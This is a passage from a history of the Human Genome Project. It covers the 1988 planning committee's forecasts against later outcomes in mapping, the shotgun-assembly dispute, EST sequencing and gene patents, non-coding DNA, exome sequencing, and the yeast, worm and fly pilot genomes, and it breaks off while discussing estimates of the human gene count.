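Mortimer Mendelsohn, who chaired the department's advisory committee and worked at Lawrence Livermore, one of the department's laboratories, wrote that the project needed "strong central control" and that only the department had the background to provide it. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that choosing any single agency would start a long fight in Congress. A majority of the council's committee wanted one agency but declined to say which. The department's *History of the DOE Human Genome Program* says the council recommended a major role for NIH, but the committee did not recommend this. NIH and the department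 settled the matter themselves by agreeing to cooperate.

### How the maps turned out

The mapping went roughly to schedule, though often by methods the committee had not chosen. The committee had planned to build the linkage map from places where a particular enzyme cuts some people's DNA but not others'. Geneticists instead built it largely from short repeated sequences whose length varies from person to person, and the finished map was about as detailed as the committee wanted. Researchers looking for disease genes could use it without waiting for the sequence.

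The physical map changed more. In 1989 four members of the committee, Olson, Hood, Cantor and Botstein, proposed using short, unique sequences as common landmarks. Any laboratory could look up a landmark's sequence and make its own copies of that piece of DNA, so laboratories could compare their maps without sending clones to one another. This removed one reason for a central stock. The 1995 physical map followed this approach.

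The ordered clones were more disappointing. The committee had high hopes for clones grown in yeast, which could hold up to 500,000 bases, ten times as much as the bacterial clones of the time. It also worried, rightly, about whether clones would be stable. Many yeast clones turned out to combine pieces from different parts of the genome. The sequencing centres mostly used a newer type of bacterial clone instead, and researchers were still putting those in order in the late 1990s. The earlier landmarks helped, but the project had to rebuild much of its clone collection.

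### The argument over skipping the map

By 1997 some scientists doubted that sequencing the human genome required ordered clones. The geneticist James Weber and the computer scientist Eugene Myers proposed a whole-genome shotgun. Laboratories would break the genome into random pieces, read both ends of each piece, and have a computer assemble all the reads at once. The two ends of a piece lie a roughly known distance apart, so a pair of reads can bridge a repeated sequence that would otherwise interrupt the assembly. Weber and Myers argued that this would be faster and cheaper than mapping clones first.

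Philip Green of the University of Washington, whose software the public sequencing centres used, replied the same year that a mapped clone contains only a small part of the genome, so there are far fewer copies of each repeat for the computer to confuse. Laboratories can also share out the clones and correct mistakes one clone at a time. With a whole-genome shotgun, laboratories might not discover that the assembly had failed until they had spent most of the money.

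The dispute became much more urgent in May 1998, when Craig Venter announced that his company would use the shotgun method. Maynard Olson, who had served on the council's committee, opposed the plan. In June he told a House subcommittee that he expected catastrophic problems with the assembly and more than 100,000 "serious" gaps, meaning gaps where nobody could tell the order and direction of the pieces on either side.

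Celera's 2001 paper reported about 102,000 gaps within the connected stretches of its whole-genome assembly. These were not serious gaps in Olson's sense, because pairs of reads had established the order and direction of the sequence around them. But Celera had added the public project's sequence data to its own and used public maps to place its pieces on the chromosomes, which made the result a poor test of the method. Three leaders of the public project, Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, made this objection in 2002, and Myers and his colleagues disputed it.

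In 2004 Celera's scientists published an assembly made from the company's own reads. It covered most of the genome, a better result than Olson had predicted. But other researchers found that it lacked much of the DNA that occurs in long, nearly identical copies, as Green's argument would suggest. By the late 1990s laboratories could get a useful sequence without ordered clones, but they needed the clones for the hardest regions. This is only weak evidence against the 1988 decision, because nobody had assembled even a bacterium's genome by this method until 1995, and that genome had fewer than 2 million bases.

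### Large centres and cheaper sequencing

The public project eventually built large centres. NIH began pilot projects for large-scale human sequencing in 1996 and moved to full production in 1999, concentrating its money on three centres: the Whitehead Institute, Washington University in St. Louis and Baylor College of Medicine. These three, together with the Sanger Centre and the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute, did most of the sequencing. Competition from Venter sped up the change. NIH chose its centres much as the committee had recommended, by trying out several groups and then giving more money to the most productive.

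The committee's forecasts for sequencing itself were surprisingly good. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos reported that by November 2002 the project could finish more than 1.4 billion bases a year at less than 9 cents each. The committee had hoped for 1 billion a year by 2000. The cost per base had fallen from between $1 and $2, an 11- to 22-fold improvement before allowing for inflation, and the committee had planned for a 25-fold improvement. The sequence was also more accurate than the committee had asked for. The project's standard was one error in 10,000 bases, and the committee would have accepted one in 1,000.

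The committee had wondered whether progress would come from scaling up automated versions of existing methods or from revolutionary new ones. For the reference genome, the answer was automation, because the centres used faster machines to run the Sanger method. New methods came into wide use only after the project ended, as NHGRI's cost records show:

| Date | Cost of a million bases of raw sequence | Cost of one human genome |
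|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $5,292 | $95 million |
| March 2003 | $2,986 | $54 million |
| October 2007 | $397 | $7.1 million |
| January 2008 | $102 | $3.1 million |
| January 2011 | 23 cents | $21,000 |
| May 2022 | 0.6 cents | $525 |

These costs are for raw sequence, before anyone has checked it and closed the gaps, so they aren't directly comparable to the committee's $1 to $2 for a finished base. The cost of a genome fell by less than half between September 2001 and March 2003, then by a factor of about 100,000 over the next 19 years. Most of the fall in cost therefore can't be credited directly to the genome project, although NIH continued to fund new sequencing technology after 2003.

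The machines that brought the cost of sequencing down after 2007 read very short pieces of DNA, at first only a few dozen bases long. Laboratories could make sense of those pieces cheaply because they had a reference genome to compare them with, so the later drop in cost does not mean that the planners should have waited even longer.

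## Sequencing only expressed genes or the whole genome

The 1988 plan settled when to sequence, but many biologists still doubted that most of the genome was worth sequencing. Estimates at the time were that 5 percent or less of it coded for protein, and cells copy that part into messenger RNA. A laboratory could turn the messenger RNA into cDNA and sequence only that. Robert Weinberg wanted American researchers to start this way. In Britain, Sydney Brenner persuaded the Medical Research Council, the country's main public funder of medical research, to do so. According to *Gambling on a shortcut to genome sequencing*, a 1991 news report in *Science*, the American position was that biologists needed the entire sequence.

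The National Research Council committee had accepted part of the argument. It expected most human sequencing in the near future to be of cDNA, because sequencing was still expensive. But it gave two reasons for eventually sequencing the whole genome. Once sequencing became cheap, picking out the genes first would take more work than sequencing everything. A full sequence was also "certain to reveal unsuspected sequences having important functions", especially ones that control genes.

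### How laboratories make cDNA and ESTs

Most messenger RNA ends in a long run of A's, so researchers can use a matching run of T's to pull it out of a ground-up tissue sample. The T's also give an enzyme called reverse transcriptase a place to start copying the RNA into a strand of complementary DNA (cDNA). A second enzyme builds the matching strand. Researchers then insert each copy into a small ring of DNA and put the rings into bacteria. This produces a cDNA library, a collection of bacterial colonies that each carry one cDNA.

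A cDNA is usually much shorter than the gene it came from. In human DNA, a gene's coding sequence is split into pieces called exons, separated by non-coding stretches called introns. The cell cuts the introns out of the messenger RNA, so the cDNA contains only the joined exons.

To make ESTs, researchers pick colonies at random and run one sequencing reaction from the end of each cDNA, which yields a few hundred bases with some errors. They then search databases for a match. If they find none, they may have a new gene. Other laboratories can make their own copies from the published sequence, as they do with landmarks on a physical map.

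Picking at random is a problem because a gene's share of the library depends on how much messenger RNA it makes. *A new set of ESTs and cDNA clones from full-length and normalized libraries*, a study of citrus plants, gives typical figures for a cell. Ten to 20 very active genes, with several thousand RNA copies each, account for at least a fifth of the messenger RNA. Several thousand other genes have fewer than ten copies each.

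Suppose a cell contains 300,000 messenger RNA molecules. A gene with 3,000 copies supplies one clone in 100, and a gene with 5 copies supplies one in 60,000. A laboratory that reads 60,000 random clones will read the common gene about 600 times. Its chance of missing the rare gene altogether is

(1 − 1/60,000)^60,000 ≈ 0.37.

To cut that chance to 5 percent, the laboratory would have to read about 180,000 clones, and about 1,800 of them would come from the common gene.

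Researchers can reduce the waste by normalising the library. As *Quantitative comparison of EST libraries requires compensation for systematic biases in cDNA generation* explains, they heat the cDNA until its two strands separate, then let the strands pair up again briefly. Strands from common genes pair up fastest. They remove the pairs and sequence what is left, which is richer in rare genes. But they can no longer tell from the library how active each gene was. Normalising also doesn't help with genes that the tissue never switched on. To find a gene that is active for only a few days in the embryo, researchers have to make a library from an embryo of that age.

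### Venter's brain genes

Craig Venter ran one of the world's largest sequencing laboratories at NIH's institute for neurological disorders. He had asked the genome centre for money to sequence human chromosomes, but in April 1991, after long delays, he withdrew the request and turned to cDNA.

His group published its first results that June in *Complementary DNA sequencing* (1991). The group found 337 new genes from more than 600 random clones of human brain cDNA. Forty-eight of these resembled genes from other organisms, such as yeast and fruit flies, which gave a first clue to what the new genes did. The following February, *Sequence identification of 2,375 human brain genes* (Adams, Dubnick and colleagues, 1992) brought the group's total to more than 2,500 new genes.

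This was a very good yield. At about 400 bases per clone, sequencing the first 600 clones meant reading some 240,000 bases, or about 700 for each new gene. If the genome held 100,000 genes, as many biologists then thought, a laboratory reading chromosomes from end to end would read 30,000 bases for each gene. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of ESTs, because an EST covers only part of its gene.

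Venter's group expected to tag most human genes within a few years at a fraction of the cost of sequencing the genome. In July 1992 Venter announced that he was leaving NIH to head the new non-profit Institute for Genomic Research, which would do this on a much larger scale. According to *Patenting Human Genes* (Berkowitz and Kevles, 1998), a venture capital group gave the institute $70 million over ten years, about a fortieth of the genome project's planned budget. Venter did not think ESTs made the genome project unnecessary. James Watson did not object to sequencing expressed genes, but he wanted the project's complete maps finished first.

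### Patents and Watson's departure

Watson's objection was to patenting the sequences. In June 1991 NIH applied for a patent on Venter's 337 genes, and in February 1992 it added 2,375 ESTs. For nearly all of them, Venter had only a fragment of the gene and didn't know its function, but the first application claimed the whole gene and the protein made from it. The second application still claimed the genes but not the proteins.

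A lawyer at the biotechnology company Genentech suggested the idea to Reid Adler, NIH's head of technology transfer. Adler worried that once NIH published the fragments, nobody could patent the full genes, and companies would have little reason to develop drugs from them. With a patent, NIH could offer a company an exclusive licence.

Many companies took the opposite view. A firm might spend years working out what a gene did and then find that someone who had read 400 bases of it already held a patent. A committee of the Industrial Biotechnology Association warned that companies would stop developing products and race to sequence genes instead. Watson called the plan "sheer lunacy" and said "virtually any monkey" could do the sequencing. France, Italy and Japan opposed the patents, while Britain applied for its own to avoid being left behind.

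The dispute resulted directly from collecting data before anyone had a hypothesis about it. For years, NIH and others had patented complete genes of known function without much controversy. The new method identified thousands of genes without showing what most of them did.

Watson resigned on 10 April 1992. His resignation letter to Bernadine Healy, the NIH director (1992), gives no reason. Veggeberg reported in *Watson Departure Vexes Genome Experts* that Watson had recently attacked Healy for supporting the patents, and BioWorld later gave their conflict over the patents as the reason he left. But Berkowitz and Kevles point out that Watson was also being criticized for owning shares in a biotechnology company and refused to sell them. The patents were probably the main cause, though the share dispute makes it hard to be sure they were the only one.

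The Patent Office rejected the application that August, mainly on the grounds that the sequences were obvious and not new. NIH appealed, but its new director, Harold Varmus, withdrew the application in February 1994, when it covered 6,869 ESTs. By then companies had followed NIH's example, and Incyte filed for patents on more than 40,000 ESTs. Whether ESTs could be patented remained unsettled until 2005, when a federal appeals court rejected a patent on maize ESTs because the applicants had shown no specific use for them.

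### Whether sorting cost more than reading everything

The committee's prediction about sorting was wrong when the goal was a rough list of genes. In 1996 LaDeana Hillier and her colleagues at Washington University described 280,000 human ESTs of around 350 bases each. Together these came to about 100 million bases, or 3 percent of the genome's length, whereas the genome project had to read most of the genome several times over.

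The committee was closer to the truth about compiling a complete list of genes. It had expected most of the effort to go into weeding out repeated copies of the same clones, and this did become a problem. NIH later set up the Mammalian Gene Collection to obtain a cDNA with the full coding sequence of every human gene. Its laboratories began by screening random clones. To get the genes that were still missing, they had to switch to copying chosen genes one at a time, and they had some made chemically. Both methods require knowing the sequence beforehand, and by then researchers could look much of it up in the genome. In 2009 the collection covered 92 percent of the human genes with well-documented RNA copies.

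The committee overestimated how well computer programs could find genes in raw DNA. It thought they could already identify "virtually all genes" in a sequence, missing only the occasional short exon. But human exons are short and the introns between them are often thousands of bases long, so the programs of the 1990s made frequent mistakes about where genes began and ended. Both teams that published the human genome in 2001 relied heavily on cDNAs and ESTs to find the genes. The genome project would therefore have needed a large cDNA collection even if nobody had proposed sequencing cDNAs instead of the whole genome.

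### What lay outside the coding sequence

The committee's other prediction proved much more accurate. It expected a comparison of human and mouse DNA to turn up conserved sequences like those found in fruit flies. Its example in 1988 was a 3,500-base stretch of DNA that controls a fruit fly gene called *engrailed*. When researchers compared the stretch in two fly species, they found more than 50 short blocks that evolution had kept the same, and suspected that most were places where regulatory proteins attach.

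In 2002 the Mouse Genome Sequencing Consortium estimated that natural selection had preserved about 5 percent of the genome since humans and mice diverged. Protein-coding sequence makes up only about 1.5 percent of the genome, so most of the preserved DNA does not code for protein. In 2006 Len Pennacchio and his colleagues tested 167 of the best-preserved non-coding sequences by putting them into mouse embryos next to a gene that turns cells blue. Forty-five percent switched the gene on in a consistent pattern. Because the team had picked the most promising sequences, the rate for preserved non-coding DNA in general may be lower.

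Some of these switches are far from the genes they control. The gene *Sonic hedgehog* helps to shape the hand, and its limb switch is about a million bases away, inside an intron of an unrelated gene. In 2003 Laura Lettice and her colleagues found single-base changes in that switch in families whose members are born with extra fingers. The coding sequence of *Sonic hedgehog* is normal in these families, so anyone who read only the cDNA would conclude that the gene had nothing to do with the condition.

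Other non-coding DNA contains genes whose final product is RNA. A cDNA library includes some of these. In 1991, researchers used cDNA clones to help identify *XIST*, whose RNA shuts down one of the two X chromosomes in women's cells. But ordinary libraries miss microRNAs, which are about 22 bases long and turn down the activity of other genes, because they lack the run of A's that researchers use to collect messenger RNA. Biologists found the first microRNA in a roundworm in 1993. Once they knew what to look for, they could search whole genomes for more, and they have since found hundreds in humans.

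(How much of the non-coding DNA does anything useful remains in dispute, with estimates running from under 10 percent of the genome to the 80 percent that the ENCODE consortium controversially claimed in 2012.)

The evidence most relevant to disease comes from genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which scan many people's DNA for variants that are more common in those with a disease or trait. Lucia Hindorff and her colleagues reviewed the early studies in 2009 and found that 88 percent of the associated variants lay in introns or between genes. In 2012 Matthew Maurano and his colleagues put the non-coding share at 93 percent. They also found that about three-quarters of the non-coding variants either lay in stretches of DNA open to regulatory proteins or were always inherited together with a variant in such a stretch.

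These percentages are easy to overinterpret. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so the variant a study identifies is often not the one responsible. Nearly all of the genome is also non-coding, so most hits would fall there even if they were scattered at random. Hindorff's group found protein-altering variants about four times as often as chance would predict, which makes coding DNA a better place to look, per base, than non-coding DNA.

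Still, someone who looked only at coding sequence would miss most of the signals. Researchers have worked out how some of the non-coding ones act. In 2010 Kiran Musunuru and his colleagues traced a difference in cholesterol levels to one base between two genes on chromosome 1. One version of that base creates a binding site for a regulatory protein, which makes a nearby gene more active in the liver.

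### Exome sequencing

GWAS mostly concerns common variants, each with a small effect. Rare inherited diseases usually come from a severe fault in a single gene, and the advocates of selective sequencing turned out to be largely right about them.

The exome is all the exons in a genome. To sequence it, a laboratory breaks a patient's DNA into small pieces and mixes them with short probes that match the known exons. Pieces containing exons stick to the probes. The laboratory washes away the other pieces, sequences the ones that stuck and compares them with the reference genome. Unlike cDNA sequencing, this works from a blood sample whatever the disease, because every cell's DNA contains the exons of all its genes, including genes the cell never uses.

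Sarah Ng and her colleagues at the University of Washington first used the method to find an unknown disease gene in 2010. They sequenced the exomes of four people, from three families, who had Miller syndrome, a rare condition that affects the face and limbs. They discarded every variant that also appeared in public databases or in the exomes of eight other people. The syndrome's inheritance suggested that each patient had two faulty copies of the same gene, and only one gene, *DHODH*, had two of the remaining variants in every patient. The team then found *DHODH* mutations in three more families.

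They had no candidate gene when they started, so they were doing discovery science, on 1 or 2 percent of the genome.

An exome then cost far less to sequence than a whole genome, so researchers could study many more patients. Exome sequencing became a standard way to find genes for rare diseases and, soon afterwards, to diagnose patients. Its advocates often claimed that the exome contains 85 percent of the mutations with large effects on disease. This figure is somewhat doubtful, because geneticists had spent decades looking for such mutations mainly in exons and would have found few in regulatory DNA even if many were there. Exome sequencing misses the *Sonic hedgehog* switch, as cDNA sequencing does, and it often misses large rearrangements of chromosomes.

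Sequencing only a patient's exons also depends on the Human Genome Project's more or less indiscriminate sequencing of the reference genome, which advocates of selective sequencing had wanted to avoid. The probes have to match exons whose positions are already known, and a computer needs the reference genome to place the short reads.

By 2022 sequencing a whole genome had become so cheap that leaving out the non-coding DNA saved at most a few hundred dollars, and the laboratory had to pay for the probes. The committee's prediction about the cost of sorting may therefore come true for patients, about 30 years later than it expected. But exomes still produce much less data to store and interpret.

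### The last 8 percent

The 8 percent of human DNA missing from the 2003 sequence was nearly all highly repetitive. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium filled it in with machines that read much longer pieces. Some read about 20,000 bases at a time very accurately, and others read more than 100,000 with more errors. Reads of these lengths can span many repeats and reach the unique sequence on either side.

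In an ordinary cell, the copies of each chromosome inherited from the two parents differ slightly, and in repetitive DNA a computer can't easily tell these differences from differences between repeats. The consortium also avoided this problem by using cells from an abnormal pregnancy in which an egg had lost its own DNA and the sperm's had doubled, so both copies were almost identical.

In 2022 Sergey Nurk and his colleagues published the result, a sequence of 3.055 billion bases. About three-quarters of the new or corrected DNA consists of short sequences repeated over and over, mostly around the centromeres, the points where a dividing cell attaches to its chromosomes to pull them apart. Much of the rest consists of long stretches that exist in several nearly identical copies. The new sequence also includes the short arms of five chromosomes, which contain the genes for ribosomal RNA. These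 genes produce most of the RNA in a cell, yet they were almost entirely missing from the reference because hundreds of copies sit in long rows. Even in 2022 the consortium didn't read every row from end to end, and it filled some in with the estimated number of typical copies.

The cells had no Y chromosome, so the consortium sequenced one from another donor and published it in 2023.

Nurk's group predicted 1,956 additional genes in the new sequence but expected only 99 of them to code for proteins, and many look like extra copies of known genes. Two more decades of work added little for someone who wanted a list of human proteins, so the planners of 2003 were sensible not to wait.

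Correcting the rest of the reference was more useful. Where the old version was missing one copy of a duplicated gene, reads from both copies aligned to the one that was present, and the differences between them looked like mutations. In 2022, Sergey Aganezov and his colleagues re-analysed the genomes of 3,202 people against the new sequence, which removed tens of thousands of false variants from each person's results. In a set of 269 medically important genes, the number of false variants fell by a factor of up to 12. Exome sequencing uses the same reference and is open to the same mistakes, so a laboratory that reads only exons also benefits from having the repeats in the right place.

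## Yeast, worm and fly genomes as pilots

Before the two drafts of the human genome appeared in 2001, laboratories sequenced the genomes of baker's yeast, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. They did so partly to find out which methods worked on millions of bases before trying them on 3 billion. They also wanted to interpret human genes by comparing them with those of species that are easy to experiment on. The National Research Council had called such comparisons essential in 1988.

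A form of inherited colon cancer shows how such a comparison works. In 1993 researchers noticed that tumours from some patients had many changes in short repeated DNA sequences. Micheline Strand and her colleagues found that yeast made the same kind of mistake when it lacked certain genes for repairing copying errors, and suggested that the patients had faults in the human versions. By the end of the year two groups had traced many cases to one of these human genes, *MSH2*. The yeast genome was not finished until three years later, so this is good evidence for studying yeast but not for sequencing its whole genome.

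| | Yeast | Worm | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 1996 | December 1998 | March 2000 |
| Bases sequenced | 12 million | 97 million | about 120 million, out of 180 million |
| Who did it | 92 small laboratories and five larger centres | Two large centres | A company with academic partners |
| Method | Mapped clones | Mapped clones | Whole-genome shotgun, with some clones |
| Predicted protein-coding genes | 5,885 | 19,099 | 13,601 |
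| Share with no known function | about 50% | about 60% | about 50% |

The last row is only a rough comparison, because each group had its own way of deciding whether it knew what a gene did.

### Yeast and the small laboratories

The yeast project began in 1989, when André Goffeau of the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium organised a network of European laboratories. In *Life with 6000 Genes*, Goffeau, Barrell and colleagues (1996) contrasted this network with the "factory" approach of the large sequencing centres, joking that some of the factory staff had never seen yeast outside a bottle of beer. Most of the network's scientists already studied yeast and cared about what the sequence meant.

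The network produced 55 percent of the sequence and the centres produced the rest. As a check, the network and one large centre both sequenced the same 170,000 bases, and each made only one or two errors per 100,000. The genome as a whole was probably less accurate, with about 30 errors per 100,000 by the group's estimate. Genome sequencing gave work to small laboratories in Europe, although the critics of 1990 had expected it to shut them out.

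Small laboratories were too slow for the human genome. The most productive ones finished 200,000 bases a year with two or three people, so each person was about as fast as a skilled worker had been in 1987. Goffeau's group expected large centres to do most sequencing in future. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute, automation at the American and British centres helped finish the yeast genome about two years early.

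Geneticists had identified perhaps 1,000 yeast genes before the project, so the sequence added nearly 5,000. Biologists had claimed that yeast lacked histone H1, one of the proteins that package DNA, but the sequence revealed its gene on chromosome 16. It also revealed the gamma tubulin gene, on chromosome 12, after several groups had searched hard for it.

Researchers could classify about half of the predicted proteins by comparing them with known ones. They often learned only a protein's general type, such as a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. They still needed experiments to find out what the kinase was for.

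Nearly half of the proteins then known to be defective in inherited human diseases had some similarity to a yeast protein. BioWorld reported one example, a yeast gene related to the one mutated in ataxia telangiectasia, a disease that makes people more susceptible to cancer.

### The worm and the two large centres

Two groups, at Washington University in St. Louis and the Sanger Centre, sequenced the worm genome. They already had a map of ordered clones, made to help worm geneticists find genes. In 1990 they began a pilot of 3 million bases, and yourgenome's *C elegans* describes its completion in three years as an important proof of principle for the human project. Full funding followed in 1993. According to the Human Genome Project Information Archive, the whole effort took nine years and 2 million reads of about 500 bases each.

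The yeast project helped with sequencing the worm. About a fifth of the worm genome existed only in clones grown in yeast, and DNA from these clones always contained some yeast DNA. The C. elegans Sequencing Consortium (1998) explained in *Genome Sequence of the Nematode C. elegans* that the groups put off sequencing these clones until the yeast genome was complete and a computer could recognise the contamination. In hindsight, they would have started sooner.

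About 42 percent of the predicted worm proteins resembled a protein from outside the nematodes, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*, and most of those matches gave some clue to function. Another 34 percent resembled only other nematode proteins, few of which anyone had studied. The remaining 24 percent matched nothing. The consortium thought that an animal needs many genes to build a body, and that biologists knew less about these than about the genes that keep a single cell running.

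Seven months after Celera announced that it would sequence the human genome without mapping clones first, the consortium wrote that it would "almost certainly" map them first if it were starting again. The National Human Genome Research Institute said it had moved the human project's completion date two years earlier partly because the worm groups' methods had succeeded. Competition from Celera was surely another reason.

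### Shotgun assembly of the fly

Celera sequenced the fly with the Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project (BDGP), a publicly funded group, and other academic laboratories. In *The Genome Sequence of Drosophila melanogaster*, Adams, Celniker and colleagues (2000) wrote that they aimed to test the whole-genome shotgun before using it on the human genome and to give fly researchers a good sequence. Craig Venter went further in a statement quoted in The Scientist, saying that a successful fly assembly would validate the approach for "complex genomes".

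Myers, Sutton and colleagues (2000), in *A Whole-Genome Assembly of Drosophila*, explained how Celera and its partners sequenced the fly genome. Celera broke fly DNA into pieces of about 2,000 and 10,000 bases and read around 550 bases from each end. Its partners supplied further pairs of reads from the ends of clones about 130,000 bases long. Together they produced about 3.2 million reads, enough for nearly 15-fold coverage of the 120 million bases that Celera hoped to assemble.

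A computer program then compared all the reads and recorded an overlap wherever two of them shared at least 40 bases with fewer than 6 percent mismatches. It found 212 million overlaps, many of them false matches between copies of a repeated sequence.

So the program first joined reads only where no other overlap contradicted the join. Most of the resulting stretches were correct, but in some the program had piled up reads from several copies of a repeat as though there were only one. It could detect this from the number of reads. Suppose a stretch should contain about λ reads if it occurs once in the genome. Two copies piled together should contain about 2λ. If reads fall at random, a stretch with k reads gets the score

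A = λ − k ln 2,

which is the logarithm of how much more likely that number of reads is with one copy than with two. For a stretch of 10,000 bases, λ was roughly 260. With 260 reads the score is about 80, and with 520 it is about −100. Celera treated a stretch as unique only if it scored above 10. About 9,400 stretches passed, with an average length of 12,200 bases.

Next, the program used the known distance between paired reads to put these stretches in order. About one pair in 300 was wrong, so the program required at least two pairs to agree. This produced scaffolds, which are ordered stretches separated by gaps of roughly known size. Finally, the program filled as many gaps as it could with repetitive sequence, starting with pieces that several pairs supported and ending with pieces placed by little more than a best guess.

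The method worked well on the fly genome. Celera assembled 26 scaffolds longer than 100,000 bases from shotgun data alone, and together they spanned about 116 million bases. Adding the clone sequences from the public projects closed about a quarter of the gaps but joined only two of the large scaffolds. The fly assembly was a much cleaner test of the method than Celera's first human assembly, which relied more heavily on public data.

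### Why the fly did not settle the question

Repeated sequences were the main danger for the shotgun method, and the fly genome has relatively few. Myers and colleagues classed 9.5 percent of their assembly as repetitive, while about half of the human genome consists of recognisable repeats. Most of the troublesome fly repeats were also short enough for a 10,000-base piece to span. Many human repeats are far longer, and some have almost identical copies.

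Even in the fly, the sequence was less reliable inside repeats. Celera compared part of its assembly with a region of 2.9 million bases that other researchers had already finished. The two versions differed at about 5 bases in 100,000 outside repeats and about 380 in 100,000 inside them. Celera's assembly program had put 3,500 bases of the wrong sequence into one repeat.

Celera had higher coverage for the fly than for its 2001 human assembly, where its own reads provided only about fivefold coverage. When it repeated the fly assembly with only 6.5-fold coverage, the large scaffolds still contained most of the sequence, but the gaps in them increased from 1,887 to 7,111. The flies also came from an inbred strain, so the two copies of each chromosome were more alike than they are in humans.

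The project also left out a third of the fly genome, the regions around the centromeres, because they consist mostly of short repeats that could not be cloned reliably.

Closing the remaining gaps took longer than Celera expected. There were 1,299 when the sequence was published in March 2000, and Myers and colleagues thought there could be fewer than 100 by the end of July. The version released that October still had about 1,300, according to the BDGP. *Release 2.5 Drosophila Genomic Sequence* describes how BDGP scientists finished the shotgun sequence by using the ends of mapped clones to sort Celera's reads into clone-sized batches. They then assembled each batch separately.

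The fly assembly was still a very useful sequence after less than a year's work, and it showed that critics of the shotgun method had been too pessimistic about an animal genome with few repeats. But it couldn't show how well the method would work on the hardest parts of human DNA.

### Switching off genes one at a time

Celera invited more than 40 scientists, mostly fly researchers, to spend two weeks interpreting the fly's genes. They assigned a broad function to about 7,400 of 14,113 predicted transcripts, slightly more than half. Most of these functions were inferred from similar sequences, as they had been for yeast and the worm. A laboratory usually has to disable a gene to find out what it does.

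Genes are easy to delete in yeast. If researchers give a yeast cell a piece of DNA whose ends match the sequence on either side of a gene, the cell often replaces the gene with that piece. The piece includes a gene for antibiotic resistance, so only cells that have made the swap survive the antibiotic. Once the genome sequence was available, an international group could do this for nearly every gene. It also gave each strain two short DNA "barcodes" that no other strain had.

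In 2002 Guri Giaever and her colleagues described the collection, which covered 5,916 genes, or 96 percent of those then recognised. Of these genes, 1,105 were essential to yeast even with plenty of food. The group grew the surviving strains together in one flask under each of six conditions, such as high salt, and counted the barcodes to see which strains grew more slowly.

The barcodes let researchers test the common assumption that the genes a cell turns up under stress are the ones it needs to survive that stress. In four of the conditions, fewer than 7 percent of the genes that became significantly more active were also necessary for the best growth. Although the barcodes were not designed around a hypothesis, they provided clear evidence against one that many laboratories relied on.

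Most of the deletions did little harm in ordinary laboratory conditions. Goffeau's group had expected something like this in 1996, because yeast has many similar genes, and some that look redundant might matter only in its natural habitat of rotting figs and grapes. In 2008 Maureen Hillenmeyer and her colleagues tried the collection in more than 1,000 tests with drugs and other stresses, and found that 97 percent of the deletions affected growth in at least one.

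Deleting every gene in the worm would have been much harder. In 1998 Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and their colleagues discovered that double-stranded RNA matching a gene shuts the gene down in worms, because the cell destroys the gene's messenger RNA. Researchers soon found that they could trigger this process, called RNA interference, by feeding worms bacteria that make the double-stranded RNA.

Using the genome sequence, Ravi Kamath, Julie Ahringer and their colleagues made 16,757 strains of such bacteria, covering about 86 percent of the worm's predicted genes. In 2003 they reported visible effects, such as death, sterility or abnormal movement, for 1,722 genes. About two-thirds of these genes had not been linked to any effect before.

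Other laboratories could use the same bacteria to study their own questions. To learn how worms regulate fat, Kaveh Ashrafi, Gary Ruvkun and their colleagues fed worms each of the 16,757 strains along with a dye that was supposed to stain fat. They found 305 genes whose loss reduced the staining and 112 whose loss increased it. Some of these genes had relatives known to regulate fat in mammals, which made the result plausible. But in 2009 Ruvkun's laboratory reported that the dye, when fed to living worms, mainly marks a different cell compartment from the one that stores most of the fat, so researchers had to check the list again with better methods.

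Both collections depended on knowing the whole genome sequence, and both saved laboratories from disabling thousands of genes themselves. But the techniques for disabling genes came from small groups that were not sequencing genomes. Fire and Mello discovered RNA interference while trying to work out why an existing method of silencing genes behaved oddly.

### What the pilots predicted about the human project

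The worm project was the best guide to how the human project would go. Two large centres showed that they could sequence an animal genome from mapped clones, then went on to sequence a large part of the human genome. The C. elegans Sequencing Consortium also argued that calling a genome of this size finished means little, since researchers will go on correcting it for years. When *Genomics in C. elegans* reviewed the field in 2005, the worm sequence had grown to 100.3 million bases and had no gaps, while the human sequence had gaps until 2022.

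Forecasts of speed and cost were too cautious. In 1996 Goffeau and colleagues doubted that anyone would complete the fly genome before the end of the century. They expected that sequencing 10 million continuous bases in a year for less than $5 million, or 50 cents a base, would soon become routine. By late 2002, sequencing for the human project cost less than 9 cents a base.

The pilots were less informative about mapping. In *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project and Genomics*, Donohue and Love describe the geneticist Maynard Olson's objection that yeast and the worm both had good maps before sequencing began. The human genome had no comparable maps, so the success of those two projects was little help in estimating how long it would take to make them. Goffeau's group had credited much of its speed to yeast's almost gapless clone collections.

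Finding genes was also easier in the smaller genomes. Yeast has a gene about every 2,000 bases, and introns interrupt only 4 percent of its protein-coding genes. In the worm, 92 percent of computer-predicted introns exactly matched those researchers had confirmed from RNA. The consortium's count of 19,099 worm genes was within about 3 percent of the 2005 figure. Human genes are much more spread out. In 2000, biologists had just counted the genes of a yeast, a worm and a fly, but they still disagreed widely about how many genes humans have.

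## Predictions of the number of human genes

In 1988 the National Research Council committee assumed that humans had about 100,000 genes, and the genome project's first five-year plan repeated the figure in 1990. In 1992 Bernadine Healy, then the NIH director, told Congress that there were "well over 100,000", according to *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)*, an online exhibit by Ledbetter and Utz. Today's catalogues list about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

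### Where 100,000 came from

The committee did not explain its figure of 100,000 genes, but used it to calculate how much of the genome codes for protein. At about 1,000 coding bases per gene, the total would be 100 million bases, or 3 percent of the genome. In *The Gene Guessing Game*, Dunham (2000) identified two likely sources of the number.

The first was a simple division, which he credited to a 1992 essay by Walter Gilbert. If an average gene is 30,000 bases long, introns included, the genome has room for

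3,000,000,000 ÷ 30,000 = 100,000 genes.

The 30,000 looks like a wild guess, since the committee's own table of gene sizes ran from 800 bases for a globin gene to more than 2 million for the muscular dystrophy gene. It was actually quite good. When laboratories finished chromosomes 21 and 22, the genes on them averaged at least 28,000 bases. The mistake was to assume that genes fill the genome from end to end. On those two chromosomes they took up only 32.4 percent of the sequence, and the corrected sum is

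3,000,000,000 × 0.324 ÷ 28,000 ≈ 35,000 genes.

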